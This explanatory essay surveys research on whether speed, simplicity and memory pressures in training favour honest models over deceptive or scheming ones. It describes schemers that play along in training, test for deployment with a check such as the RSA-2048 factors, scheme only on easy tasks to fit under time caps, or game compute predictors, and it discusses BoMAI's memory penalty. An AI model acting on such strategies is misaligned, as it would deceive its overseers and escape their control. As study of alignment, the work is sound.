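# Whether compute and efficiency pressures change the algorithms and goals that models learn

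## What efficiency pressure is and how training applies it

Efficiency pressure is anything in the training of an AI model that lowers the model's score, or its chance of being selected, for using more of some resource, such as memory, running time or written text. Developers mostly apply it to save money, or because it tends to produce models that handle new inputs better. It may also have an unplanned effect on which methods and goals a model learns. Two programs can give the same answers on every training example but use different methods or pursue different goals. Training that scores only the answers would not favor either program, but a penalty on resource use could favor the one that uses less.

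A model that learns to add two-digit numbers could store all 10,000 sums, or it could add digit by digit and carry, as schoolchildren do. Both methods give the same answers on two-digit numbers, so only a test on larger numbers could reveal which one the model uses from its answers alone.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. In these mazes, the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, but in a maze with blue doors and a few other objects that are red, they would lead the agent to different places. Detecting red probably takes less circuitry than detecting doors, so efficiency pressure could favor the goal of reaching something red, which the designers did not intend.

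### How models learn

Training produces the program inside a modern model. The model is a neural network, a large collection of numbers called weights, arranged in layers, and training sets the weights by gradient descent. The training software calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, a measure of error. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. In the simplest case, the loss depends only on the network's outputs, so two programs with the same outputs have the same loss.

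A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. In a language model it produces one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The number of layers is fixed, so one pass can take only a fixed number of steps in sequence. Reasoning models get around this limit by writing a chain of thought, which is text that comes before the answer. Every token they write becomes input to the next pass, so a longer text means a longer computation. Musat (2026) recounts in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that, in theory, a network of bounded depth cannot run every program, but a transformer (the standard design for language models) that writes intermediate tokens can, given enough room.

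Some of the programs that training might find would themselves carry out a search. Hubinger and colleagues call a model of this kind a mesa-optimizer; a plainer name is "learned optimizer". It searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They contrast it with a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but doesn't search for anything. A learned optimizer's objective can differ from the one its designers trained it on, provided it produces good scores in training, as "reach something red" does.

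Deceptive alignment is the extreme case, in which a model behaves well in training because doing so serves a different goal that it plans to pursue later. This is also called scheming, and in Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) the later goal is power, for the model itself or for other AIs. Such a model gives the right answers throughout training, so the loss on those answers does not differ between it and an honest model that gives the same answers. If training does favour one over the other, it must be because of something other than their answers, possibly the amount of computation each uses.

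### What can carry a price

| Resource | What one counts | A typical price |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | Bits needed to write the program down | A limit on file size |
| Running time | Steps the program takes on an input | A charge for each extra round of computation |
| Circuit size | Logic gates in total | A limit on the width and number of layers |
| Circuit depth | Gates on the longest path from input to output | A limit on the number of layers |
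| Parameter norm | Overall size of the weights | Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every update |
| Active neurons | Neurons that respond to a given input | A penalty on activity |
| Connections | Weights that are not zero | Pruning, the removal of weak connections |
| Written tokens | Length of the chain of thought | A length penalty in the reward |

Program length, running time and circuit size are related but different measures of efficiency. A loop that repeats one instruction a million times is very short to write down but slow to run, and an equivalent circuit is large because it has to lay out every round in gates. A lookup table, which stores its answers instead of computing them, is long to write down but quick to run, and its circuit is large but shallow. The number of gates therefore reflects both length and running time, while the number of bits reflects only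 length. In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) observes that choosing the smallest circuit that fits the data works about as well as choosing the shortest program, except on tasks where the program's running time far exceeds its length.

Unlike the other entries in the table, a small parameter norm is not something anyone wants for its own sake. But weight decay is used almost universally, so it matters what the norm stands in for. Two theorems give partial answers. Musat's theorem concerns looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, with weights stored at a fixed precision. As functions get more complex, the smallest norm needed to compute one (raised to a suitable power and measured in units of the smallest non-zero weight) approaches K / log₂ K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that function. If the formula already held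 at a million bits, the network would need about 50,000 weights of the smallest non-zero size. Each would account for about 20 bits, nearly all of them encoded in the weight's position among the others, since a low-precision value stores very little.

So for these networks, penalizing the norm is close to penalizing description length. But the theorem is about the best possible network, and gradient descent may never find it. Jacot's result ties the norm to circuit size in residual networks, where every layer adds its output to its input. This norm weights each connection by its effect on the output, so the result does not carry over directly to ordinary weight decay. The guarantee is also loose, since minimizing the norm might leave a circuit of a million gates where 1,000 would be enough.

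Neither theorem makes the norm a stand-in for running time. A looped network with tiny weights can run for as long as it likes.

### Penalties, budgets and built-in biases

The most direct way to price a resource is an explicit penalty. The designers minimize

task loss + λ × amount of the resource

where λ (lambda) is the price. Length penalties have this form and weight decay works in much the same way. If two programs have exactly equal task loss, any λ above zero makes the cheaper one the better solution. If the cheaper one is slightly less accurate, the size of λ matters. Designers could in principle put a penalty on description length itself. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that penalties exist for transformers which would, in the limit of large resources, compress any dataset as well as possible up to a constant, but it also reports difficulty in optimizing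 them.

A second method is a hard budget. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest in which more than 1,000 people competed to build the best predictor of web text whose weights and training code total at most 16 megabytes, or roughly 130 million bits. Entrants stored weights at lower precision. One got good results by running two layers repeatedly, which adds steps but hardly any bits, a sensible trade when bits are scarce. The contest also had a ten-minute limit, but it applied only to training, so it did not penalize the finished model for taking more steps.

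Unlike a penalty, a budget does not discourage any use below its limit. Running time inside a forward pass mostly works like a budget. A standard transformer runs all its layers for every token, so reaching an answer after ten layers saves no time. A limit on model size, however, can act like a penalty. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training pushes a model of a given size to perform as well as it can. When the model is too small for everything it could usefully learn, capacity used for one task is unavailable for the others. The effective penalty for using that capacity is the performance it would have added in its best alternative use.

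The third source of pressure is a bias in the learning method. Even without a penalty and with spare capacity, neural networks tend to fit simple functions more readily than complicated ones. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models this tendency as a form of data compression. Musat lists several ordinary features of training that reduce the norm even when no one intends them to, including the randomness of the updates, the choice of starting weights and early stopping. These biases have no coefficient λ that a designer could read or increase.

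### Formulas for short and fast programs

Description length comes from algorithmic information theory, which Hutter (2007) introduces without much mathematics in *Algorithmic Information Theory*. The description length of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed general-purpose computer. A string of 64 alternating zeros and ones has a short description ("32 repetitions of 01"), while a typical random string has no description shorter than itself. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives, as an example, a cruder measure for neural networks, which is the number of weights times the number of bits per weight. By this measure, a network with a billion 16-bit weights has a description length of 16 billion bits.

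A simplicity prior is a preference, among programs that do equally well, for the one with the shorter description. The standard version gives a program of L bits the weight

2^(−L)

which is the chance of producing that program by flipping a coin for every bit. Each extra bit halves the weight. Part of the appeal is that short programs are scarce. At most 2^k predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer, so when k is small and one of them fits a lot of data, luck is an unlikely explanation.

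This prior ignores time altogether. A program that takes longer than the age of the universe counts as much as a quick one of the same length. The prior is also uncomputable, because some programs never halt and no general method can identify them all. Levin's cost deals with both problems by adding the logarithm of the number of steps, t:

L + log₂ t

The logarithm has a reason behind it. Suppose someone looks for a solution by running all programs side by side, and gives a program of L bits a share 2^(−L) of the total time. A program that needs t steps then finishes after about 2^L × t steps of the whole search, and the logarithm of that number is Levin's cost. One more bit of length and one doubling of running time delay the search equally, so they cost the same. (Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, an article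 that first appeared in 1984, uses natural logarithms for both terms. This changes the unit and leaves the ranking alone.)

Jürgen Schmidhuber turned the idea into a probability distribution, the speed prior, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. He started from a postulate: the total probability of everything that no method can compute within time t should be inversely proportional to t. To get there he runs programs in phases. Phase i gives 2^(i−L) steps to every program whose length L is at most i, so each phase takes about twice as long as the one before. The speed prior of an output x is then

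S(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−i) × (the sum of 2^(−L) over all programs that produce x in phase i)

*The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) contrasts the simplicity prior, which is based on the shortest way of describing an object, with a prior based on the fastest way.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) studied a close variant with weights 2^(−L) / t in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*. They considered sources whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length). On n symbols from any such source, they proved that the variant's expected loss exceeds that of a predictor who knows the source by at most the order of √(n log n). If a program generates the sequence in polynomial time without randomness, both the variant and Schmidhuber's original make a number of errors that grows only like log n. However, no polynomial-time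 method can compute either prior in general.

### Three programs and several prices

Suppose three programs solve a task equally well. Program A is 100 bits long and takes 2^40 steps, about 1.1 trillion. Program B is 130 bits long and takes 2^20 steps, about a million. Program C, a lookup table, is 10,000 bits long and takes 32 steps. The table below gives each program's total penalty, in bits, under four different penalty rates for time.

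| Price of time | A | B | C | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time is free | 100 | 130 | 10,000 | A |
| Levin's cost: one bit per doubling | 140 | 150 | 10,005 | A |
| One bit per 1,000 steps | about 1.1 billion | about 1,179 | about 10,000 | B |
| One bit per 10 steps | about 110 billion | about 104,988 | about 10,003 | C |

Under Levin's cost, A wins although it runs a million times longer than B, because each doubling of runtime counts as only one bit. A factor of a million is about 20 doublings, and A is 30 bits shorter. If every step instead adds the same penalty, A wins only when one bit is worth more than about 37 billion steps. B wins from about 106 to 37 billion steps per bit, and the lookup table wins below that range. A hard limit of two trillion steps admits all three programs, so it doesn't help choose between them. A limit of a billion excludes A, and a limit of a thousand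 leaves only the table.

Calling one of these programs "the efficient one" therefore requires specifying the resource and how much weight it gets. Even "running time" is ambiguous, because it can mean the total number of steps or the number that must happen in sequence. If B could do its work in parallel, 1,024 steps at a time, it would finish in 1,024 rounds. Counting every ten rounds as one bit, its total would be about 232 bits, and it would easily beat the table at a weighting where it lost before. Graphics chips do many calculations in parallel, so total work and the number of sequential steps can differ greatly in real models.

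Description length is similarly loose because it depends on the programming language. Hutter notes that switching to another general-purpose computer changes all description lengths by at most a constant, which matters little for very long objects. It can matter here, where A is 30 bits shorter than B. A language with B's main subroutine built in might well make B the shorter program. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that every predictor corresponds to some measure of description length, and so has some simplicity bias. A claim that training favors simple programs therefore needs to specify the language in which they are simple.

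Despite its name, Schmidhuber's speed prior can favour a slower program even more strongly than the plain simplicity prior does. Filan and colleagues show that it gives a program of length L and running time t a weight of about 2^(−2L) / t, so length counts twice and time once. The simplicity prior favours A over B by a factor of 2^30, around a billion, while Schmidhuber's speed prior favours A, the slower program, by 2^40, around a trillion. The variant with weights 2^(−L) / t also favours A, but only by a factor of about a thousand. Schmidhuber's argument that fast programs win is about ever longer sequences, where a slow program's running time grows without limit while its length stays fixed, so it doesn't imply that the faster of two given programs gets more weight. Writers on AI safety often use "speed prior" more loosely, for any preference for fewer steps among programs that do equally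 well, which favours C.

There are four competing views on how such pressures affect trained models. The first is that limits on time discourage deception, because a deceptive model has to work out how to deceive as well as do its task. The second is that a fast or simple program can still have the wrong goals, since the number of steps or bits it uses doesn't determine what those goals are. The third, which has roots in neuroscience, is that scarcity makes internal codes orderly, and perhaps easier to read, because a system short of energy or neurons can't sustain a wasteful code. The fourth and most sceptical is that ordinary training applies too little of any of these pressures to make much difference.

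## The case that time limits work against deception

A model that deceives its trainers has to do more reasoning than an honest one, which can go straight to the task. The deceptive model has to conclude that good behavior in training serves its real goal, work out what counts as good behavior, and keep checking whether training is over. If training penalizes computation, this extra reasoning counts against the deceptive model without raising its score on the task. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a survey of the idea, compares the two models to two employees. One does the job the boss assigned, while the other also thinks about how the job might help him take over the boss's position. If there were only enough time for the job itself, the second employee would have to stop scheming.

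Paul Colognese's *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) presents the argument almost as a proof. It counts any computation that doesn't contribute to the training score as misbehavior. For any program that misbehaves, we can imagine a second program that does only the useful computation, and so gets the same score with less computation. The program that reaches a given score with the least computation therefore can't misbehave, provided that training can find the second program. That condition may not hold, and Evan Hubinger has sketched a proof that for some tasks the smallest circuit is deceptive.

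*Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of Hubinger's case that deception is likely, accepts that deceptive models are slower and use more computation than aligned ones. It also argues that they are simpler, so the dispute is largely about how much speed matters relative to simplicity.

### Storing a goal or working it out again

In *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, Yonadav Shavit (2022) compares three imaginary programs. All three are learned optimizers with the same search procedure and the same knowledge, including that a world exists outside training.

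- The fast honest program stores the goal that earns reward in training and pursues it directly. "Honest" means little here, because the stored goal only has to fit the training tasks and may lead to bad behavior elsewhere.
- The simple deceptive program stores the simplest goal possible, which has nothing to do with the task. On every task it reasons that it can serve this goal only outside training, and that to get there it has to do what its trainers want. It then works out what they want and does it.
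- The fast deceptive program stores both goals, plus a test for whether it is still in training. The test might look for the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is so hard to factor that the answer would not turn up in a training task. Until it sees them, the program pursues the training goal.

| Program | What it stores beyond the shared parts | What it computes beyond the shared search |
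|---|---|---|
| Fast honest | Training goal | Reads the training goal |
| Simple deceptive | Simplest goal, code that links the task to the outside world | Plans for the outside world, works out the training goal |
| Fast deceptive | Training goal, simplest goal, deployment test | Reads the training goal, runs the test |

The fast deceptive program contains everything in the honest one plus extra code, so it is at least slightly longer and slower. Any penalty on program length or running time therefore favors the honest program, however the two are weighted.

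The simple deceptive program is harder to rule out because it may be shorter. Suppose the training goal takes G bits to store, the simplest goal S bits and the linking code J bits. Working out the training goal takes R steps, planning for the outside world takes W steps, and reading a stored goal takes r steps. If each step costs λ bits, the honest program has the lower total when

G − S − J < λ × (R + W − r)

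The left side is what the deceptive program saves in length and the right side is what it pays in time. S, J and W all help the honest program, and r should be small, so a rough version is

G < λ × R

In words, honesty wins when storing the training goal costs less than rederiving it on every task.

Suppose the deceptive program is 1,000 bits shorter than the honest one but takes 5,000 more steps. The two score equally if the penalty on time is one bit per five steps. At one bit per step, the honest program wins by 4,000 bits, but at one bit per 100 steps, it loses by 950. Levin's measure adds only one bit each time the running time doubles. If the honest program takes 10,000 steps and the deceptive one takes 15,000, the difference in time adds about 0.6 bits, and the deceptive program wins by more than 999. The penalty on time therefore has to be fairly steep for this argument to work.

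Shavit suspects that storing a fact usually takes less computation than rederiving it, since a search has to go through wrong candidates before it reaches the right answer. He sees a hint of this in chess programs, whose rules of thumb have kept improving. Making up for a few years of those improvements takes an exponential increase in computing power. He also cites a 2021 result by Jones on simple board games, in which a player that uses twice its opponent's computation wins only about two games in three. He calls the intuition vague and suggests that researchers measure how much computation existing models need to rederive a fact.

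One commenter on the post objected that a capable optimizer has to understand the task anyway, so working out the training goal would take almost no extra computation. Shavit answered that an honest program could also work out the goal. A program that finds out what is wanted and does it is shorter than one that starts from a separate goal and arrives at the same instruction.

Even so, if this reply is right, the deceptive program is at only a slight disadvantage, because the two programs would spend nearly the same time on each task.

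Another commenter doubted that training produces a general search procedure with its goal stored separately. Shavit agreed that real models would look nothing like his programs, but argued that the comparison applies to learned optimizers of any design. The doubt still matters for the formula, because G has no clear value if a network's goals are spread across many habits and rules of thumb.

The argument also covers only one route to deception, in which training selects a deceptive program because it is simpler. Shavit describes another, in which a model picks up a bad goal early, later learns that it is in training, and then protects that goal. And the argument doesn't apply to a model that is trained to guard diamonds and learns to fool the cameras its trainers rely on. Fooling the cameras earns reward, so the model isn't spending time on a separate goal.

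### Why a cap lets scheming through

Colognese distinguishes two kinds of time pressure. Among programs that perform equally well, a maximum speed prior favors the one with the least computation available on any single task, while an average-case speed prior favors the one that uses the least computation on average across the training tasks.

Suppose four tasks take an honest program 20, 40, 60 and 100 steps, and no task may take more than 100. A deceptive program could spend ten extra steps scheming on each of the first three tasks and do only honest work on the hardest, taking 30, 50, 70 and 100 steps. Both programs stay within the cap, so the cap doesn't rule out the deceptive one. But the honest program averages 55 steps and the deceptive one averages 62.5, so a penalty on average computation would favor the honest program.

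A time limit could still rule out a program that has to scheme on every task, including the hardest. But a model that can tell easy tasks from hard ones could scheme only on the easy ones, where it has time left over.

### Ways to charge for time

In theory, designers could search only among programs that use at most C steps on average, starting with a small C and raising it until some program reaches a required score. An honest program should reach that score first, because a schemer with the same skill needs more steps. Colognese offers this as a model for more practical methods.

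Shavit's version lets a network run several times on each task, starting with few runs and adding more if performance is poor. Colognese calls these repeated runs pondering. The network's output becomes part of its next input, so it can use the output as a scratchpad. The method depends on increasing the computation in small steps. If an honest program needs 3.2 runs' worth of computation and a deceptive one needs 3.8, going from three runs to four gives both enough. With a network a fifth of the size, they would need 16 and 19 runs, so training could stop at 16, which is enough only for the honest program. But a network that is too small may never learn the task, however many runs it gets.

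Giving every task the same number of runs limits the maximum but doesn't reduce the average. To reduce the average, Colognese suggests penalizing it directly or training a second model to predict how many runs each task needs. A deceptive model might manipulate that predictor to get more time, so he advises training the predictor separately. Commenters on Shavit's post pointed to a method in which the network gives a probability of stopping after each run, and its answer is the average of the outputs weighted by those probabilities. Shavit worried that later runs could produce larger outputs to make up for their lower weight.

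Early exit limits computation within a single forward pass. Designers attach an output to each of several layers and penalize the network for relying on the later ones. This penalizes average computation and adds little to the compute needed for training, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. A penalty that is too small has no effect, and one that is too large makes the network fail at hard tasks. Colognese also notes that a model that was already deceptive could deliberately give bad early answers to get more time. The survey adds that nothing prevents deception in the early layers.

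Shavit expects developers to keep the number of runs per task low even if they aren't concerned about safety, because more runs per task leave less time for other training examples. With a fixed total computing time T, a network that runs k times per task can train on T/k tasks, so going from four runs to five reduces the number of training examples by a fifth.

Memory would weaken all of these methods. If a model can carry notes from one task to the next, it could use 1,000 steps to work out a deceptive plan once and then reuse it on 10,000 tasks, which averages a tenth of a step per task plus the time to look the plan up. Shavit therefore recommends against giving models memory that lasts across training episodes. Tests for deception should strengthen the methods, because a deceptive model has to use computation to avoid the tests.

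Too much pressure for speed can also hurt generalization, since the fastest program may be a lookup table that fails on new inputs. Colognese proposes testing for this during training and keeping only programs that generalize. Hubinger also argues that selecting strongly for speed makes models perform substantially worse. As networks grow, their performance on new data can improve, then worsen around the size at which they can just fit all the training data, and then improve again. The smallest network that fits the data would therefore be near the worst point. The survey argues in response that size may be a poor measure of speed, because a network can be wide and still have few layers. Carlsmith also reports Rohin Shah's point that current models don't fit all their training data anyway.

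### Ten steps against a million parameters

Carlsmith tries to estimate whether the time scheming takes outweighs the simplicity of a schemer's goal. He divides the extra reasoning a schemer must do into three parts: deciding to play along, checking whether it is time to escape or take over, and, optionally, undermining human control in the meantime.

He thinks deciding to play along could be easy. Checking for the right moment to stop seems harder, at least for models not far above human level whose overseers set traps for them. He compares it to planning a coup in a police state where the police keep staging fake opportunities. A model may get caught if it checks too little, but checking too much distracts it from its task and lowers its score. Secret sabotage takes even more effort, because the model has to get away with it while humans are watching. A schemer can skip the sabotage, but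 then it spends its time doing useful work for its overseers.

His calculation covers only the decision to play along. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can take just under 10,000 sequential steps on each input. If the network must spend ten steps deciding before it can start its task, the decision uses about 0.1% of the available steps.

Carlsmith estimates how many parameters (another name for weights) a model could save by having a simpler goal. He supposes that a model has a trillion parameters, that at most 1% of them, or 10 billion, store concepts as complex as honesty, and that the model has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept would then take about a million parameters. A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would save at most 999,999, or roughly 0.0001% of the model.

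Even this is probably too generous, because a schemer has to understand honesty to fake it, so it saves only on the link between a concept and its motivation. A 50-bit label is enough to pick out any one of 2^50 concepts, so at one parameter per bit, the saving is at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

The first estimate makes the schemer's extra computation look a thousand times larger than its saving in parameters, but the two percentages are shares of different totals. The schemer uses ten extra steps and saves a million parameters, so the two balance if a step is worth 100,000 parameters. Comparing percentages assumes that a step is worth 100 million parameters, since the model has a trillion parameters and 10,000 steps. The real value of a step relative to a parameter depends on how much the training loss would change with one fewer of each. Carlsmith has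 no measurement of this. He argues only that it would be strange for such a tiny saving in parameters to outweigh a much larger share of computation. If the network finishes its task with layers to spare, however, the ten extra steps don't affect the training loss, and saving even 50 parameters could favor the schemer.

Carlsmith calls the calculation hazy and lists several ways it could go wrong:

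- A model with memory might decide to play along once and store the conclusion. The stored conclusion would take up space, though, which eats into the saving from a simpler goal. Training might also keep the conclusion and discard the goal that led to it.
- The model might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its task. It would then use some of the network's width but none of its time.
- A model that runs its layers repeatedly has more steps available. If it took 10 million steps over a long answer and decided to scheme only once, the decision would use 0.0001% of them, the same share as the larger estimate of the parameter saving.
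- Training may have too much slack to respond to such small differences. The size of the scratchpad, or the point at which developers stop training, could easily matter more.

He still thinks the disadvantage of taking more time is probably larger than the advantage of a simpler goal. But he gives neither much weight, because both effects could be smaller than the noise.

### A guarantee from scarce memory

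*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) gives a formal guarantee for one idealized agent, BoMAI, although the scarce resource is memory, not time. BoMAI works in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types back observations and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, with zero reward for any remaining steps. BoMAI plans only for reward in the current episode, and anything it set in motion outside would come too late to increase that reward. It therefore has no reason to seek power in the outside world, as long as it understands its situation correctly.

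BoMAI has to learn from experience how its reward is determined, and experience may not correct a dangerous mistake. The computer stores each reward in memory. BoMAI might come to believe that the reward that counts is whatever the memory finally contains, even if someone changes it after the door opens. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into arranging such a change. The data can't rule out this belief, because it predicts events exactly as well as the correct one as long as nobody tampers with the memory.

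Cohen and colleagues rule it out by charging for memory. BoMAI considers many world-models, which are programs that predict observations and rewards. Between episodes a world-model can use unlimited memory, but during an episode it has only ℓ cells. Its initial weight is proportional to

β^ℓ

where β is between 0 and 1. If rewards depend on outside events that BoMAI causes, a world-model has to simulate those events before it can predict the reward, and this should take extra cells. The correct model can leave the outside world until the episode is over. With β at one half, 20 extra cells reduce a model's weight by a factor of about a million.

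"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" proves that the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign world-models approaches one as β approaches zero. In a benign model, rewards don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions caused during the episode. The proof first shows that a small enough β will probably end up excluding every model that needs more memory than the true one. It then assumes that every highly accurate model that isn't benign does need more memory.

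The argument depends mostly on this second step, the Space Requirements Assumption. To support it, Cohen and colleagues compared the size of ten simulated control tasks with the widest layer of the smallest network that performed above the median on each. The width ranged from 8 units, for a task described by 3 numbers, to 1,600, for one described by 24, though another task described by 24 numbers needed only 400. They present these results as a sign that researchers can test the assumption, and note that the real test would be whether adding something to an environment increases the memory needed to model it.

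The guarantee also requires that no information leaves the room during an episode, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that the true environment is among the world-models BoMAI considers. The last requirement makes the algorithm extremely impractical, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

Even with all of these assumptions, the theorem rules out ambition but not deception. BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because people could discover the errors and try again. BoMAI's goal is also fixed in advance, so the memory penalty affects only its beliefs, whereas in Shavit's argument the time penalty has to select the goal.

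An earlier version of the algorithm did penalize computation time. In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Cohen's post about that version, Paul Christiano questioned whether the special treatment of world-models was necessary. If a false model leads the agent to act on a wrong prediction, the outcome will be evidence against the model, so this can happen only finitely often. A guarantee about the distant future might therefore hold without that treatment, but a single dangerous act before then could cause a disaster. Cohen replied that his proof didn't rely on the agent trying dangerous acts and learning from them. The paper offers only an informal argument about the early period, which is that BoMAI should learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

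## The case that the fastest or simplest program can still have the wrong goals

Even if the fastest or simplest program wastes no computation on scheming, it can have the wrong goal. A program can be short because it has a simple goal that nobody intended, or fast because its goal is quick to act on. Paul Christiano raised this problem for short programs and later asked whether fast ones share it.

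### Short programs with planners inside

The Solomonoff prior is the simplicity prior applied to every possible program. Christiano argued that this prior is malign, meaning that it gives some weight to programs that would try to manipulate whoever uses it. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) develops the argument with examples.

Suppose someone uses the prior to predict the readings of a camera. The intended program simulates our universe and picks out the camera, so it needs bits to specify the laws of physics and the camera's place and time. Another program simulates a universe with much simpler laws and reads its predictions off some spot in it. If that universe runs long enough, intelligent beings may evolve there, discover how simple their physics is, and conclude that people elsewhere give the beings' universe weight when making predictions. The beings could write correct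 camera readings at that spot until an important decision depends on one, and then write whatever serves them.

This program can be short because it doesn't store the camera's location. The beings inside the simulation work it out, which may take an enormous number of steps, but the simplicity prior doesn't penalize steps. If the simulation took 10^120 steps, Levin's complexity measure would add about 400 bits, and a fixed penalty per step would rule the program out.

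The argument is disputed even as theory. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* objects that the prior is uncomputable, so no being inside a program could strictly use it or simulate anyone else using it. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, describes a different doubt. If good reasoning implies that we may live in a simulation whose operators will tamper with the data, then a prior that takes this seriously is correct, and there is no attack. Wyeth has since partly come around to Christiano's view. The argument is at most a warning about neural networks, since nobody trains them by searching all programs with unlimited time. In *Simplicity arguments*, part of his report on scheming, Carlsmith doubts that arguments assuming unlimited computation deserve much weight, if any.

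In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Evan Hubinger argues, without relying on simulated universes, that the shortest program that solves a hard enough task probably has a bad objective. He observes that many very short programs are powerful optimizers, because a general search procedure and a simple objective take few bits. The shortest program that solves the task is probably one of these. Many such optimizers would gain something from being selected, such as a chance to act against their designers later, so they would perform well in training whatever their objective. Most objectives, especially the simplest ones, aren't the one the designers want. Hubinger adds that the argument doesn't carry over straightforwardly to real machine learning.

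The talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) compares three models that perform perfectly in training to three people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, so he studies it. Blaise Pascal would rather do something else, but he follows it to stay out of hell. There is essentially one way to be the first kind of model and several ways to be the second, while a huge range of goals would produce the third.

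### How much simpler a schemer's goal could be

Carlsmith distinguishes several meanings of "simple". Hubinger mostly means the length of the code if someone rewrote the network's algorithm in an ordinary programming language, and that length depends on the language. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters a network uses for the algorithm, because training creates pressure to use fewer of them, since freed parameters can do other useful work. Some people also call a hypothesis simple when they only mean that it is likely. In that sense, "schemers are simpler" just restates the conclusion that schemers are more likely.

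Hubinger's comparison also assumes that the candidate models have the same knowledge and search procedure, and differ only in what fills a "goal slot". Carlsmith questions this, because a schemer has to reason about why reward is useful and when to defect, and that reasoning could take extra parameters as well as extra time. The intended goal can also be simple, such as "get gold coins in this episode". Hubinger has suggested elsewhere that minimizing next-token prediction error is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals.

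A schemer also has to understand the intended goal, even when it is complicated, so specifying that goal takes only a pointer to a concept the model already has. Carlsmith imagines the concepts in a numbered database, with the intended goal at place 12,634 and reward at place 35,364. Those numbers take 14 and 16 bits to write. If at least one goal that motivates scheming is among the first 100 places, 7 bits are enough, so the schemer saves 7 to 9 bits. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best way to make the simplicity argument, although he doubts that networks store concepts this way. He used the same reasoning to estimate that the schemer saves no more than about 50 parameters.

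If training selected strongly for the simplest goal, and "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, a model trained only to collect gold coins would end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, even though hydrogen had never mattered in its training. Carlsmith finds this hard to believe. If concepts become simpler to specify when training makes them prominent, as one could reply, that would also favor the intended goal and reward, which are among the most prominent.

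Strong selection for simplicity also weakens the motive to scheme. A schemer usually complies with training to keep further training from changing its goal, but complying doesn't protect the goal if training will keep simplifying it.

There is also less reason to expect a simplicity bias in goals than in beliefs. A learner that prefers simple beliefs does well because many patterns in the world are simple, but goals don't have to match patterns in the world. Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, but that the difference may be very small.

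### Counting goals and counting programs

According to a related argument, which counts possible goals rather than comparing their simplicity, training will probably produce a schemer because many more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behavior. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, respond that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize.

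One example is a network that learns four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems, and a function that gets the 992 right can give any answer to each of the other 99,999,008. Almost all such functions are useless on new problems. Based on their number alone, we would expect the network to fail on new problems too, but in practice networks do generalize. Training can also find bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on held-out examples and got networks that fit the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. In the space of possible weights, these networks are usually close to the good ones that ordinary training finds.

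Belrose and Pope criticize reliance on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when we have no reason to favor any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Possible outcomes also need not be equally likely, since a falling die can take any orientation but almost never comes to rest on a corner. Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a network has a goal slot. In their view, it learns many habits that apply in particular contexts, and "goal" is a label people use to summarize its behavior. They put the chance that scheming emerges on its own at perhaps 0.1% or less.

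Hubinger replied in the comments that they had counted functions when they should have counted programs. Suppose an endlessly long program is chosen by flipping a coin for each bit. If the first n bits set out a rule that fits the data, the remaining bits don't matter, so programs that begin this way make up 2^(−n) of the total. A program that memorizes the data might need 2n bits to do so, with the remaining bits free to determine its output on new inputs. Such programs make up only 2^(−2n) of the total, no matter how many ways there are to fill in the rest. With n = 20, the rule is about a million times more likely, so this way of counting predicts that networks generalize.

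A preference for simple programs can also favor deception. Suppose the intended goal takes *a* bits to specify. Saying only that the model has some long-term goal takes *l* bits, and further bits determine which one. If nearly any long-term goal will make the model play along, deceptive programs have a share of about 2^(−*l*), against 2^(−*a*) for programs with the intended goal. With *a* = 30 and *l* = 20, deception is about 1,000 times more likely, even if every particular long-term goal takes 45 bits to specify in full. Hubinger therefore expects deception because networks don't overfit, and playing along is a simple strategy that accounts for a lot of data.

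The argument then depends on whether l is smaller than a, and on whether trained networks resemble programs chosen by coin flips. Belrose answered that deep learning doesn't approximate this prior in any meaningful sense. She also denied that the prior is neutral, since it gives exponentially more weight to shorter programs. Hubinger said he was willing to count over the actual weights of a network, but he thinks nobody understands them well enough yet.

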